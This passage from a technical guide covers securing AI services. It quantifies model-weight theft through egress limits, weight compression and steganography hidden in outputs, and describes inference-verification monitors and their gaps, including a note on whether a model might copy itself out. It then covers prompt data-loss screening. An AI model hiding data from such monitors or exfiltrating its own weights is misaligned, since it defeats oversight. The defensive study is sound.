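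Anthropic's later statements have been more modest. In its February 2026 risk report, it said the controls make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It also said ASL-3 does not protect against nation-state attackers with novel methods, or against insiders with access to the systems that process weights. In April, when Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Mythos Preview might copy itself out, it rated weight security, together with other blocking and monitoring measures, as only a weak mitigating factor.

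By May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It also moved the target for the first phase of its long-term security projects from mid-May to the end of September.

The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that egress limits were still among the ten controls listed that month. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit has exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the control also omit the limit's value. There may be good security reasons for that, but nobody outside the company can work out how long a theft would take without it.

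### How long it takes to copy the weights

The calculation itself is short:

T = S / (c × f × R)

T is the time needed, S is the size of the weights, and R is the amount of data that may leave per day. The thief can shrink the weights by a factor c before sending them, and can use a share f of the outbound traffic without anyone noticing. For weights of 1 TB and an egress limit of 1 TB a day:

| Compression c | Usable share f | Time T |
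|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 1 day |
| 16 | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| 16 | 10% | 15 hours |
| 16 | 0.5% | 12.5 days |
| 1 (none) | 0.5% | 200 days |
| 160 | 0.5% | 30 hours |

The provider chooses R but cannot set it below what customers need, and the thief controls c. Both sides influence f, because the thief has to hide data in traffic that the provider is watching.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but splits f into two factors. It assumes that a thief's accounts make up at most 0.2% of a service's users and that the thief can hide data in a tenth of each response. Multiplying these gives an f of 0.02%. In the paper's example, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 3.6 TB, and 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, about 3 TB in total. Copying the weights takes 6,000 days without compression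 and 188 days with 32-fold compression.

Brown and colleagues also assume that the provider has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day. The chance of completing a theft that takes T days is then 0.999 to the power T, which rises from about 0.2% to 83% when compression cuts T from 6,000 to 188. They acknowledge that a busier thief might be easier to detect, which a constant daily chance doesn't account for.

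### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed models must run fast and work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later on other computers. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared list, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. They then rebuilt the weights and trained the model a little more to restore its performance.

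Compression cut storage for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the original amount. The same training on random weights gave 25.6%, roughly what guessing would score, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed copy. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

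Results for the larger Qwen2-7B were worse. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits per parameter (about fivefold compression) and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. The researchers used only a twentieth as much repair training for this model, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

They suspect the opposite. When they compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, the rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals. But they did not test whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions, which numerical closeness does not guarantee. A provider planning its defences should treat 16-fold compression as plausible for a large model and the 160-fold result as a warning that much higher compression may be possible.

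Training models to make their weights harder to compress has had little effect so far, increasing the difficulty by only 3% to 10%. The researchers also tried an idea Greenblatt had mentioned, repeatedly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can undo much of this mathematically, at least for a single layer, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

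Brown and colleagues preferred a watermark hidden in the weights that records where and when the provider installed that copy. They can add it in a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark can help the provider find out which server the weights leaked from, but it does not slow a theft.

### Checking that answers came from the model

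A thief who controls the server can use steganography to hide data in its answers, choosing among words that would all look natural. Simple filters catch weights sent as strings of numbers or gibberish, but they miss data hidden this way.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model's choice of words is almost repeatable. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer, but in practice tiny rounding differences between machines change the choice at about 2% of positions.

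Their design works as follows:

1. A trusted log records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks a random sample of answers that the thief cannot predict.
3. That server runs its own copy of the model over each prompt and answer, and calculates how likely each token was, given the seed and normal rounding differences.
4. It flags tokens that honest rounding would rarely produce, and treats them as more serious if the model itself ranked them as unlikely.
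5. The security team investigates patterns of flagged tokens.

Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the server can process the finished text in parallel, as it would a prompt. The server also needs to check only a sample. At 2 KB an answer, 1 TB a day is 500 million answers. If the thief alters 1% of them and the server checks one in a thousand of all answers, it will check about 5,000 altered answers a day.

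The check limits how much data a thief can hide without being detected. A position where the server would accept only one token can carry no hidden data, a position where it would accept two can carry one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would carry almost 17 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to copy the model. Copying a 1 TB model from a system with 1 TB of traffic a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one, which is the 200-fold slowdown the paper reports.

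The 200-day figure assumes that the thief does not compress the weights, and 16-fold compression cuts the time to 12.5 days. The slowdown is also measured against a thief who uses all the traffic, whom a simple filter would probably catch. Against one who already hides data in natural text at the 10% that Brown and colleagues assume, the slowdown is closer to 20-fold, from 15 hours to 12.5 days. That is still valuable because a security team can respond to an intrusion within 12 days but may miss one that takes 15 hours.

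The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the body gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). In a million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second up to 100. A provider would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding how many flagged tokens justify an investigation.

The guarantee also assumes that the thief does not control the checking server or the log, and has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of messages. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models, and the researchers say that specially chosen prompts might offer more places to hide data. However, 0.5% is an upper bound that a real thief might find hard to reach. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, has made "provable inference" one of its long-term security projects.

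### Sending fewer bits for each answer

Another approach, proposed by Greenblatt, is to lower R by compressing the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested three ways to do this.

The safest compression method reproduces the text exactly. An open model combined with arithmetic coding compressed a set of real chatbot conversations to 18% of the size of their tokens' binary codes. Versions of the model trained on particular subjects, such as programming or fiction, reduced this to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the version from the prompt alone.

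If the wording may change, the provider can ask the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, the rewritten answers compressed to about 4%, compared with 7% for the original answers. Accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers did not measure whether the short answers were as clear.

In the third method, a small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the replies cross the boundary, at 10 bits per answer. The questions don't have to be sent, because a copy of the small model inside the network can generate the same ones. At 500 million answers a day, the replies add up to 625 MB. A thief who controlled every reply would need 100 days to send out 1 TB of weights compressed 16-fold to 62.5 GB.

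So far, the replies convey little of the large model's ability. The experiments tested Claude Haiku, the small model, on problems that it could not solve but Claude Opus, the large model, could. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku solved 23% of these with ten replies from Opus and 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it could not in real use.

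The savings from compression and output checking can't simply be multiplied together, because exact compression removes only the predictable part of the text, which a thief could not have used to hide data. The hidden data is in the unpredictable part, which remains. If checking already limits the thief to 5 GB a day, compressing the same text from 1 TB to 100 GB still lets 5 GB through, because R in the formula falls tenfold while f rises tenfold. Exact compression still helps because it allows a much lower limit on the cable, and that limit holds even if the checking fails. Shorter answers and yes-or-no replies help more, because they leave the thief fewer tokens in which to hide data.

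Rinberg and colleagues suggest putting the strictest limits on the most capable models and having a smaller model outside write the full answers. They also point out that the same methods would help a thief fit more stolen information into each bit.

### Growing traffic

An egress limit has to rise with the number of customers, and doubling it halves T unless the weights also grow. PayPal's gateway handles 200 billion tokens a day, or roughly 800 GB of text. Most of that is probably prompts, but if a tenth is answers, PayPal receives 80 GB a day. A provider with fifty such customers would send 4 TB a day, which would cut the 12.5 days in the table to about three.

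At these volumes, a limit can only give the provider time to notice that the weights are being stolen. A service that sends 1 TB a day sends 365 TB in a year, many times the size of a few-terabyte model, so the limit cannot keep the weights in permanently, which Greenblatt hoped it might do.

Pictures and sound make the problem much worse, because they take up far more space than text. Using the estimates by Brown and colleagues, with 32-fold compression and the same share of hidden data in every medium, the copying times are:

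| What each user receives in a day | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 7 minutes |

The remedy is to generate images, speech and video on separate servers that do not hold the language model's weights. The language model then sends those servers only text, and the provider can strictly limit the traffic on that link.

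A provider can also choose how much time it needs to detect a theft and solve for the traffic limit, R. Suppose it wants 30 days to detect a theft of 3 TB of weights, and assumes 16-fold compression and a usable share, f, of 10%. The limit must then be 3,000 / (16 × 0.1 × 30) = 62.5 GB a day. If customers need 500 GB a day, the provider has to reduce f by checking outputs, detect thefts faster, or accept the risk.

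Logs, backups and engineers' remote sessions also leave the network, and they need separate limits because they require much less capacity than answers. If answers need 900 GB a day and remote sessions need 1 GB, a shared limit of 1 TB would let a thief send about 100 GB a day through a remote session without hiding anything in text. The hardest exception is the provider's own copying of weights to new servers, which looks exactly like theft. Greenblatt suggested carrying the weights between buildings on physical storage.

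### Several data centres, smaller models and physical theft

If each site has its own limit, the total amount a thief can take grows with the number of sites. For example, if ten data centres hold the same weights and each may send 100 GB a day, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and collect 1 TB a day. The provider has to add up the traffic across all sites, and an alarm at one site should lower the limits at the others.

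That is difficult when other companies own the data centers. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. In May 2025 Anthropic said such partners must have security controls equivalent to its own. Its non-exhaustive list of examples included multi-party code review and penetration testing but not egress limits. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report acknowledges that the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

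An egress limit protects smaller models less because their weights take up less space. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits a parameter takes up 60 GB. If the limit is 1 TB a day, a thief who can use 0.5% of it and compress the weights 16-fold could copy the model in 18 hours. Small models also tend to serve more traffic, since they are cheap to run, so their limits have to be looser. An egress limit therefore suits a developer's largest model best, and a company with its own small model should rely more on controlling who can log in to the server.

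A thief inside the data centre could also train a small imitation of the model and send that out instead of the full model. Redwood Research considers this hard to hide because the training would occupy many processors for a long time. It is more concerned about a thief who secretly runs the model on the provider's own machines. The model's outputs are small enough to stay under the traffic limit, so the provider has to look for unexplained use of its processors.

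A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. Greenblatt's design therefore has a single entrance, thick walls, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. Few companies would go that far, but even without these measures, a thief who has to enter the building takes a much greater personal risk than one who can work from another country.

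## Screening prompts for personal and confidential data

Size limits cannot stop a password or a card number, so the module has to scan the prompt's contents. Security teams call this data loss prevention (DLP), which means finding sensitive data as it leaves an organisation and blocking or altering it.

Most companies have four kinds of data to protect. Passwords and API keys give access to other systems, so a thief can use them immediately. Payment and identity numbers are useful for fraud. Personal data includes anything about an identifiable customer or employee, such as an address or a diagnosis. Confidential business information, such as a draft contract or an unannounced factory closure, is the hardest to detect because it looks like any other text. Leaks of personal data can be harder to repair than leaked keys, which a company can replace in minutes, because details such as a date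 of birth are permanent.

Some governments restrict what their staff may enter into AI tools. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Taiwan's cabinet forbids its staff to give generative AI any information that is confidential, personal or not yet cleared for release. Staff may use closed models on the government's own premises, depending on the data's classification. Hong Kong tells its officials not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms.

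### Why a provider's promise is not enough

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Customers cannot inspect a provider's systems to check this. The security company Dragos found a way to test such promises from outside. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, describes the method in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique canaries.

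The canaries included web links, passwords and working AWS keys for empty accounts. Each appeared in only one request, so any use of it showed which prompt someone had read, and which model, intermediary and privacy setting were involved. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the team also traced the routes that requests took. Each request contained an image link, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. The team sent slightly faulty requests too, because each intermediary wraps the error it receives in its own error, which reveals the chain of intermediaries. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

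Dragos found that attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. The largest was in late October, when Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys in a few short periods and the attackers took all of them. Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before running a model. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, which KBY Technologies points out may be before any retention setting takes effect. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR), but as Moore says, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

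The attackers tested some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and tried to add their own users so they could return. In total they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Someone used secrets from two of the providers together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers logged and read what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's servers. Customers did not always know they were using this marketplace, because one intermediary was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

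Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, had fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". The lab did this even when customers reached its models through American hosting companies. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so someone must have kept a copy of the prompt. A large American provider also fetched a link more than two months after a single request, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*.

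OpenRouter, some of whose providers were affected, responded on November 22. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it says that it removed three providers, withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some as a precaution, and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing, and wants assurances and validation before it restores ZDR status to any of the endpoints. The research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three.

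Cornelißen lists three providers that have publicly confirmed incidents:

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token, and someone used it to download stored prompts and search them for credentials | Mainly four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the full security settings and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
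| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax's own service | No period given |

The study probably understates how many people read prompts, because a canary reveals only a reader who uses it. But a fetched link does not prove that a person read the prompt. MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and opened some of them automatically. It has disabled this on the forwarding paths it has confirmed, and says it found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. The monitoring could explain automatic fetches, but not a link that turns up in a staff chat weeks later.

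Privacy settings are still worth using because they exclude providers that openly keep data. On OpenRouter, a module can set `provider.zdr` to true and `provider.data_collection` to "deny" in every request. Turning off training is weaker, since it does not exclude providers that store prompts for other reasons. Dragos also recommends choosing the underlying providers by name and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

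None of this protects a password already in the prompt. McDaniel of GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, argues for catching secrets on the employee's laptop. A check there also covers tools that do not use the module, but employees may be able to switch it off, so the module should repeat the check.

### How often prompts contain sensitive data

Most of the published figures come from Harmonic Security, which has a commercial interest in high numbers because it sells tools for controlling employees' use of AI. Riley (2026) reports in *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools* that the company raised $50 million in October. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* reports that the company's data comes from a browser extension installed at companies in the United States and United Kingdom.

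The largest study covers 22.4 million prompts from 2025 and implies that about 2.6% were sensitive, assuming each exposure was one prompt. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that 17% of the exposures, apparently 98,034, involved personal or free accounts, which would put the total at about 577,000.

Harmonic's other results are higher. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) gives 8.5% for a much smaller sample from 2024. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) gives 4.37% for the second quarter of 2025. The company Solar found confidential information in 38% of interactions with public AI services at large Russian companies, according to Открытые системы's *Почти 40% обращений сотрудников к ИИ содержат конфиденциальные данные* (2026). Solar counted source code and system settings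 as confidential, which may explain part of the gap. These figures differ too much for a company to rely on any of them, but it can measure its own rate by running the screening in shadow mode for a few weeks.

Uploaded files are much more likely than prompts to contain sensitive data. Harmonic Security found sensitive data in nearly 22% of uploaded files in the second quarter of 2025 and in 26.4% in the third. A module that screens typed text but ignores attachments would therefore miss much of the sensitive data. Harmonic's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* (2025) also reports that 57% of the sensitive data was business or legal, most of which has no fixed format to search for.

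Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data.

### Patterns and checksums for card numbers

The simplest detector looks for text with a certain shape, such as sixteen digits that start with a 4, with or without spaces. Many order numbers have the same shape. Card numbers, however, end in a check digit, which the module can test with the Luhn formula:

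1. Working from right to left, leave the last digit alone and double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit that is now above 9.
3. Add up all the digits. A valid number gives a total that ends in 0.

In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives 8 + 14 = 22. The remaining eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number is valid. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the module would ignore the number.

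One random number in ten passes the checksum test. In a spreadsheet of 1,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers, about 200 start like a Visa or Mastercard number, and about 20 of those also pass the checksum. The module can remove most of these false matches by checking for nearby words such as "card" or "expires".

International bank account numbers have a stronger check, which only about one random number in 97 passes. American Social Security numbers and dates of birth have no check digit, so the module has to rely on the surrounding words.

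### Key formats and randomness for secrets

Many companies give their keys a recognisable format so that scanners can find them. A long-term AWS access key ID, for example, starts with "AKIA", followed by 16 more characters. GitHub's tokens have a known prefix and a checksum. Rules that match these formats find many keys and tokens and raise few false alarms.

Other keys are just random characters, so the detector measures how random a string is. The usual measure is entropy, in bits per character:

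H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 characters usually scores about 4.8. The sentence "Please summarise this letter for the file" scores about 3.6, so a threshold of 4.3 would separate the two.

Passwords that people invent are much harder to detect by Shannon entropy than randomly generated keys. "Summer2026!" scores 3.1 bits per character, only slightly more than the ordinary word "accommodation", which scores 2.9. Random file names and encoded images score as high as real keys, so they can cause false alarms. The module should therefore also look for labels such as "password:" and skip known harmless formats.

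A scanner can also test whether a key works. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports that Truffle Security searched 187 million public files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. One of them gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. A module should test only its own company's keys, since trying a customer's key means logging in to the customer's account.

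### Named-entity models for names and addresses

No pattern can list every name, so the module uses a model trained on text in which people have labelled the names, places and organisations. The model uses context to give each word a label and a score. It should label "Rose Wells" as a person in "Rose Wells called about her claim", but label nothing in "the rose near the wells".

The accuracy of these models depends heavily on the language of the text. In English, a capital letter is a useful clue to a name, but German capitalises every noun, and Chinese has neither capitals nor spaces between words. Models also tend to miss names that were rare in their training text, so a detector that works well for a London office may protect customers in Lagos or Hanoi less well. A company with customers in several countries should measure recall (the share of sensitive items that a detector finds) separately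 for each language and group of names.

If the company has a list of its customers, the module can search prompts for their names. This detects those customers more reliably than a general model does, but it doesn't detect anyone who isn't on the list.

### Fingerprints of known documents

A company can register its confidential documents in advance. The module splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and stores a short code for each sequence. It then computes codes for every prompt in the same way and counts how many match the stored ones.

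A 2,000-word merger memo contains 1,996 overlapping five-word runs. If an employee pastes a 200-word passage from it into a prompt, 196 runs match, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The module should count matches instead of measuring the share of the memo in the prompt, because this passage is only a tenth of the memo but may contain the deal price.

Fingerprints do not match text that has been rewritten. Changing every fifth word leaves no run intact, and a translation shares no runs with the original. Standard contract clauses cause false matches because they appear in thousands of harmless documents, so the company should remove the fingerprint of any run that also occurs in its public documents. Someone also has to register new documents, and the most sensitive ones are often only a few hours old, so they may not be registered yet.

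### Language models as judges

A prompt might read, "Draft a note to staff for Thursday, when we tell them the Hartlepool plant is closing." It contains no number, key or person's name, and nobody has registered it. A language model can still recognise that the prompt describes an unannounced closure if its instructions say that such news is confidential.

Davis (2026), in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, argues that most commercial data loss prevention (DLP) tools still rely on patterns and keywords, although finding sensitive data depends on context. The paper tests whether language models can do better. A language model that screens prompts cannot tell whether information is already public, such as a closure the company announced last week, unless someone has told it. The model should also run on the company's own machines, because sending a prompt to an outside model leaks whatever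 is in it.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

Each detector has its own typical mistakes, so a single accuracy figure for a whole product is not very informative. Sasidharan and colleagues say the accuracy of PayPal's layer varies by the type of data, though they give no figures.

| Detector | Often misses | Often flags wrongly | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Numbers written out as words | Order numbers that pass by chance | Small for cards, but each country has its own identity numbers |
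| Key format and randomness | Passwords that people invent | File names and code identifiers | Very small |
| Named-entity model | Nicknames and names rare in its training text | Companies and streets named after people | Large |
| Document fingerprint | Rewritten text | Standard clauses | Translations do not match |
| Language model as judge | Facts that only insiders know are secret | Public facts that sound confidential | Usually weaker in languages with little training text |

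Checking a few pages of text against patterns and fingerprints usually takes less than a millisecond, and running a named-entity model takes perhaps tens of milliseconds. On AWS Marketplace, Harmonic advertises decisions in under 200 milliseconds from its own small language models. A person would hardly notice that delay, but an agent making 200 calls would wait up to 40 seconds in total.

The cost of a judge depends mainly on its size. At $3 per million input tokens, a large model costs 0.6 cents to read a 2,000-token prompt, or $600 for 100,000 prompts. A small model is far cheaper. At the top speed of the checking model in *Persona Guardrail*, one accelerator could check 100,000 prompts in just over half an hour.

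Many builders save money by running a quick detector on every prompt and the judge only on the prompts the detector flags. If the detector has 95% recall and flags 20% of harmless prompts, and the judge then confirms 95% of the flagged sensitive prompts and 10% of the flagged harmless ones, the pair has about 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. But a quick detector would not flag the Hartlepool prompt, so it would never reach the judge. Applications that handle business plans or legal work should run the judge on every prompt that goes to an outside provider.

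### Warning, blocking, redacting and pseudonymising

The mildest response to a match is a warning. Harmonic's listing describes a tool that interrupts the employee before the data leaves and explains what is risky. Warnings suit uncertain cases because the employee often knows whether a document is public, but they do not help when an agent works alone and nobody is there to read them.

PayPal's screening layer offers three stronger actions. It searches prompts with pattern rules and a purpose-trained detection model, both inside PayPal's own network, because the same date or number may be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in the next. Each use case then has its own policy:

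- Blocking refuses the whole request.
- Redaction masks or removes the sensitive values and sends the rest.
- Pseudonymisation replaces each value with a realistic stand-in of the same format, then puts the original back into the response.

Blocking is the safest of the three options for a single request, but an employee who cannot finish a task may try a personal account instead. The error message should name the type of data found and suggest what to remove, without repeating the data itself. A fourth option is to send the request to a model on the company's own machines, which keeps the data inside the company and lets the work continue.

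When PayPal's gateway pseudonymises data, it keeps the original values only while it handles the request. It also has to process the response, which is harder when the response arrives in chunks.

If a module replaces "Maria Keller" with "Anna Berg", it must also replace every later "Ms Keller" with "Ms Berg", or the model may treat the two names as different people. Because applications resend earlier messages, a module that picks new stand-ins for each request changes the old text, and the provider can no longer reuse its cached work. Permanent stand-ins avoid this, but they let the provider link all requests about the same person.

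Replacing names can also produce incorrect word forms. In Polish, the name Nowak becomes "Nowaka" in some grammatical cases. If Nowak stands in for Kowalski, a simple search and replace turns "Nowaka" into "Kowalskia" instead of the correct "Kowalskiego".

### How redaction can spoil an answer

Suppose a bank employee writes: "Maria Keller was born on 14 March 1962 and applied on 2 December 2026. Customers aged 65 or over on the day they apply get the reduced fee. Does she qualify?" She was 64 when she applied, so she does not qualify.

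| What the module sends | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "[NAME] was born on [DATE] and applied on [DATE]" | The model cannot answer |
| "Anna Berg was born on 9 August 1957 and applied on 2 December 2026" | The model says yes, because Anna Berg is 69 |
| "Anna Berg was born on 26 August 1961 and applied on 16 May 2026" | The model says no, which is correct |
| "The customer was 64 when she applied" | The model says no, which is correct |

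Sasidharan and colleagues give the masked date as an example of how redaction distorts a task, and prefer pseudonymisation for conversations because it preserves the format of each value. But a replacement date can have the right format and still be wrong. Here pseudonymisation is worse than redaction, because the module puts Maria Keller's name back into the answer and the employee sees no sign that anything went wrong.

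The third version moves both dates back by 200 days, which keeps the interval between them. Leap years can still make it fail when a birthday falls within a day of the deadline, and it can also fail when a rule depends on a fixed calendar date. The last version is the best because the application calculates the age itself and the provider never receives a date of birth.

Replacing sensitive data in a prompt can change the answer when the model has to reason about the replaced value. For example, replacing a postcode can change a delivery price, and replacing a salary can change a tax bill. Names, phone numbers and account numbers are safer to replace because the model usually only repeats them.

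### How many alarms are false

Most prompts are harmless, so screening has the same problem with false alarms as the search for fraudulent accounts. Suppose employees send 100,000 prompts and 2.6% of them are sensitive, the share implied by Harmonic's data. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 2,600 sensitive prompts, it catches 2,340 and misses 260.
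- Of the 97,400 harmless prompts, it flags 1,948.
- It raises 4,288 alarms, of which 2,340 are correct, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is about 55%.

If a person spent two minutes on each false alarm, the 1,948 would take 65 hours. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, even though recall stays at 90%:

| Share of prompts that are sensitive | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
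|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.5% | 2,340 | 487 | 83% |
| 2.6% | 5% | 2,340 | 4,870 | 32% |
| 8.5% | 2% | 7,650 | 1,830 | 81% |
| 38% | 2% | 34,200 | 1,240 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The last row is typical of a rare type of data, such as card numbers in an engineering department. A vendor that quotes a precision of 97% may have tested on data with a high share of sensitive items. A buyer should ask for the recall and the false-positive rate, then combine them with its own share of sensitive prompts to calculate precision.

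Longer prompts trigger more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one word in 10,000, at random, it will flag about 2% of harmless 200-word prompts but 39% of harmless 5,000-word ones. Coding agents and people who attach reports will therefore trigger far more false alarms than people who type short questions. Running several detectors also increases false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 0.5% of harmless prompts will together flag about 2.5%.

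### Choosing a threshold and an action for each kind of data

Most detectors give a score, and the company decides how high it must be before the module acts. If p is the probability that a match is real, L the loss from a leak and F the cost of a false alarm, the module should act when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. That gives a threshold of:

p = F / (F + L)

Suppose a wrongly blocked prompt costs an employee $5 of working time. If a leaked card number would cost $500, the module should block the prompt when the probability of aling match is above 1%. For an internal figure whose leak would cost $20, it should block only above 20%. Nobody knows these costs exactly, but rough estimates are enough to show that the two kinds of data need different thresholds. These thresholds work only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about a fifth of the matches scored at 20% turn out to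 be sensitive.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the action. Replacing a harmless name with another name usually costs almost nothing, so the module can do it at a low threshold. Blocking an hour's work needs stronger evidence. A sensible starting point is:

| Data | Main detector | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Format and randomness | Low | Block, and ask the employee to remove the secret |
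| Card and bank account numbers | Pattern with checksum | Low | Replace, since the model rarely needs the number |
| Customers' names and contact details | Customer list and named-entity model | Low | Pseudonymise |
| Dates and amounts | Pattern and context | Medium | Have the application send only what the task needs |
| Health records | Named-entity model and judge | Low | Send to a self-hosted model |
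| Registered confidential documents | Fingerprint | Several matches | Block, or send to a self-hosted model |
| Unannounced plans | Judge | High | Warn |

The right action also depends on the application. A payroll assistant cannot work if the module removes every salary, while a coding assistant should rarely receive one. PayPal sets its policies by use case because the sensitivity of the data and the tolerance for false alarms vary from one use case to another.

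### What the law asks of an employer who screens prompts

Screening protects personal data, but it also requires the employer to process what its staff write. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer needs a legal basis for this. Consent rarely works, because employees cannot easily refuse their employer. Most employers rely on their legitimate interest in protecting the data, and they have to weigh that interest against employees' privacy.

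The employer also has to tell staff in advance what it screens, why, and how long it keeps the results. Systematic monitoring of employees usually requires a written impact assessment before it starts. National law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which a company had read an employee's messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court ruled for the employee because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he had received notice, how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

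A module can meet much of this through its design. Automatic redaction intrudes less than having a manager read prompts. For most purposes, the module can record the type of data and the time without keeping the text. The few cases that need human review can go to a small trained team. The employer should not reuse the records to judge how hard people work, because it collected them for a different purpose.

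Pseudonymisation does not remove these duties, because whoever holds the mapping can still identify the people concerned. An alarm alone should not lead to disciplinary action, because the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they seriously affect a person, and almost half of the flagged prompts in the example above were harmless.

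## Checking responses before they are released

A response can contain sensitive data even if the user typed none, and it can send data to an outsider as soon as an application displays it.

### What can leak in a response

Many assistants search a company's documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. If the search doesn't check the user's permissions, an employee who asks about pay may get an answer based on a file that only the personnel department can open. The search should return only documents that the user can open. Checking the response is a poor substitute, because the module rarely has information about who can read which file.

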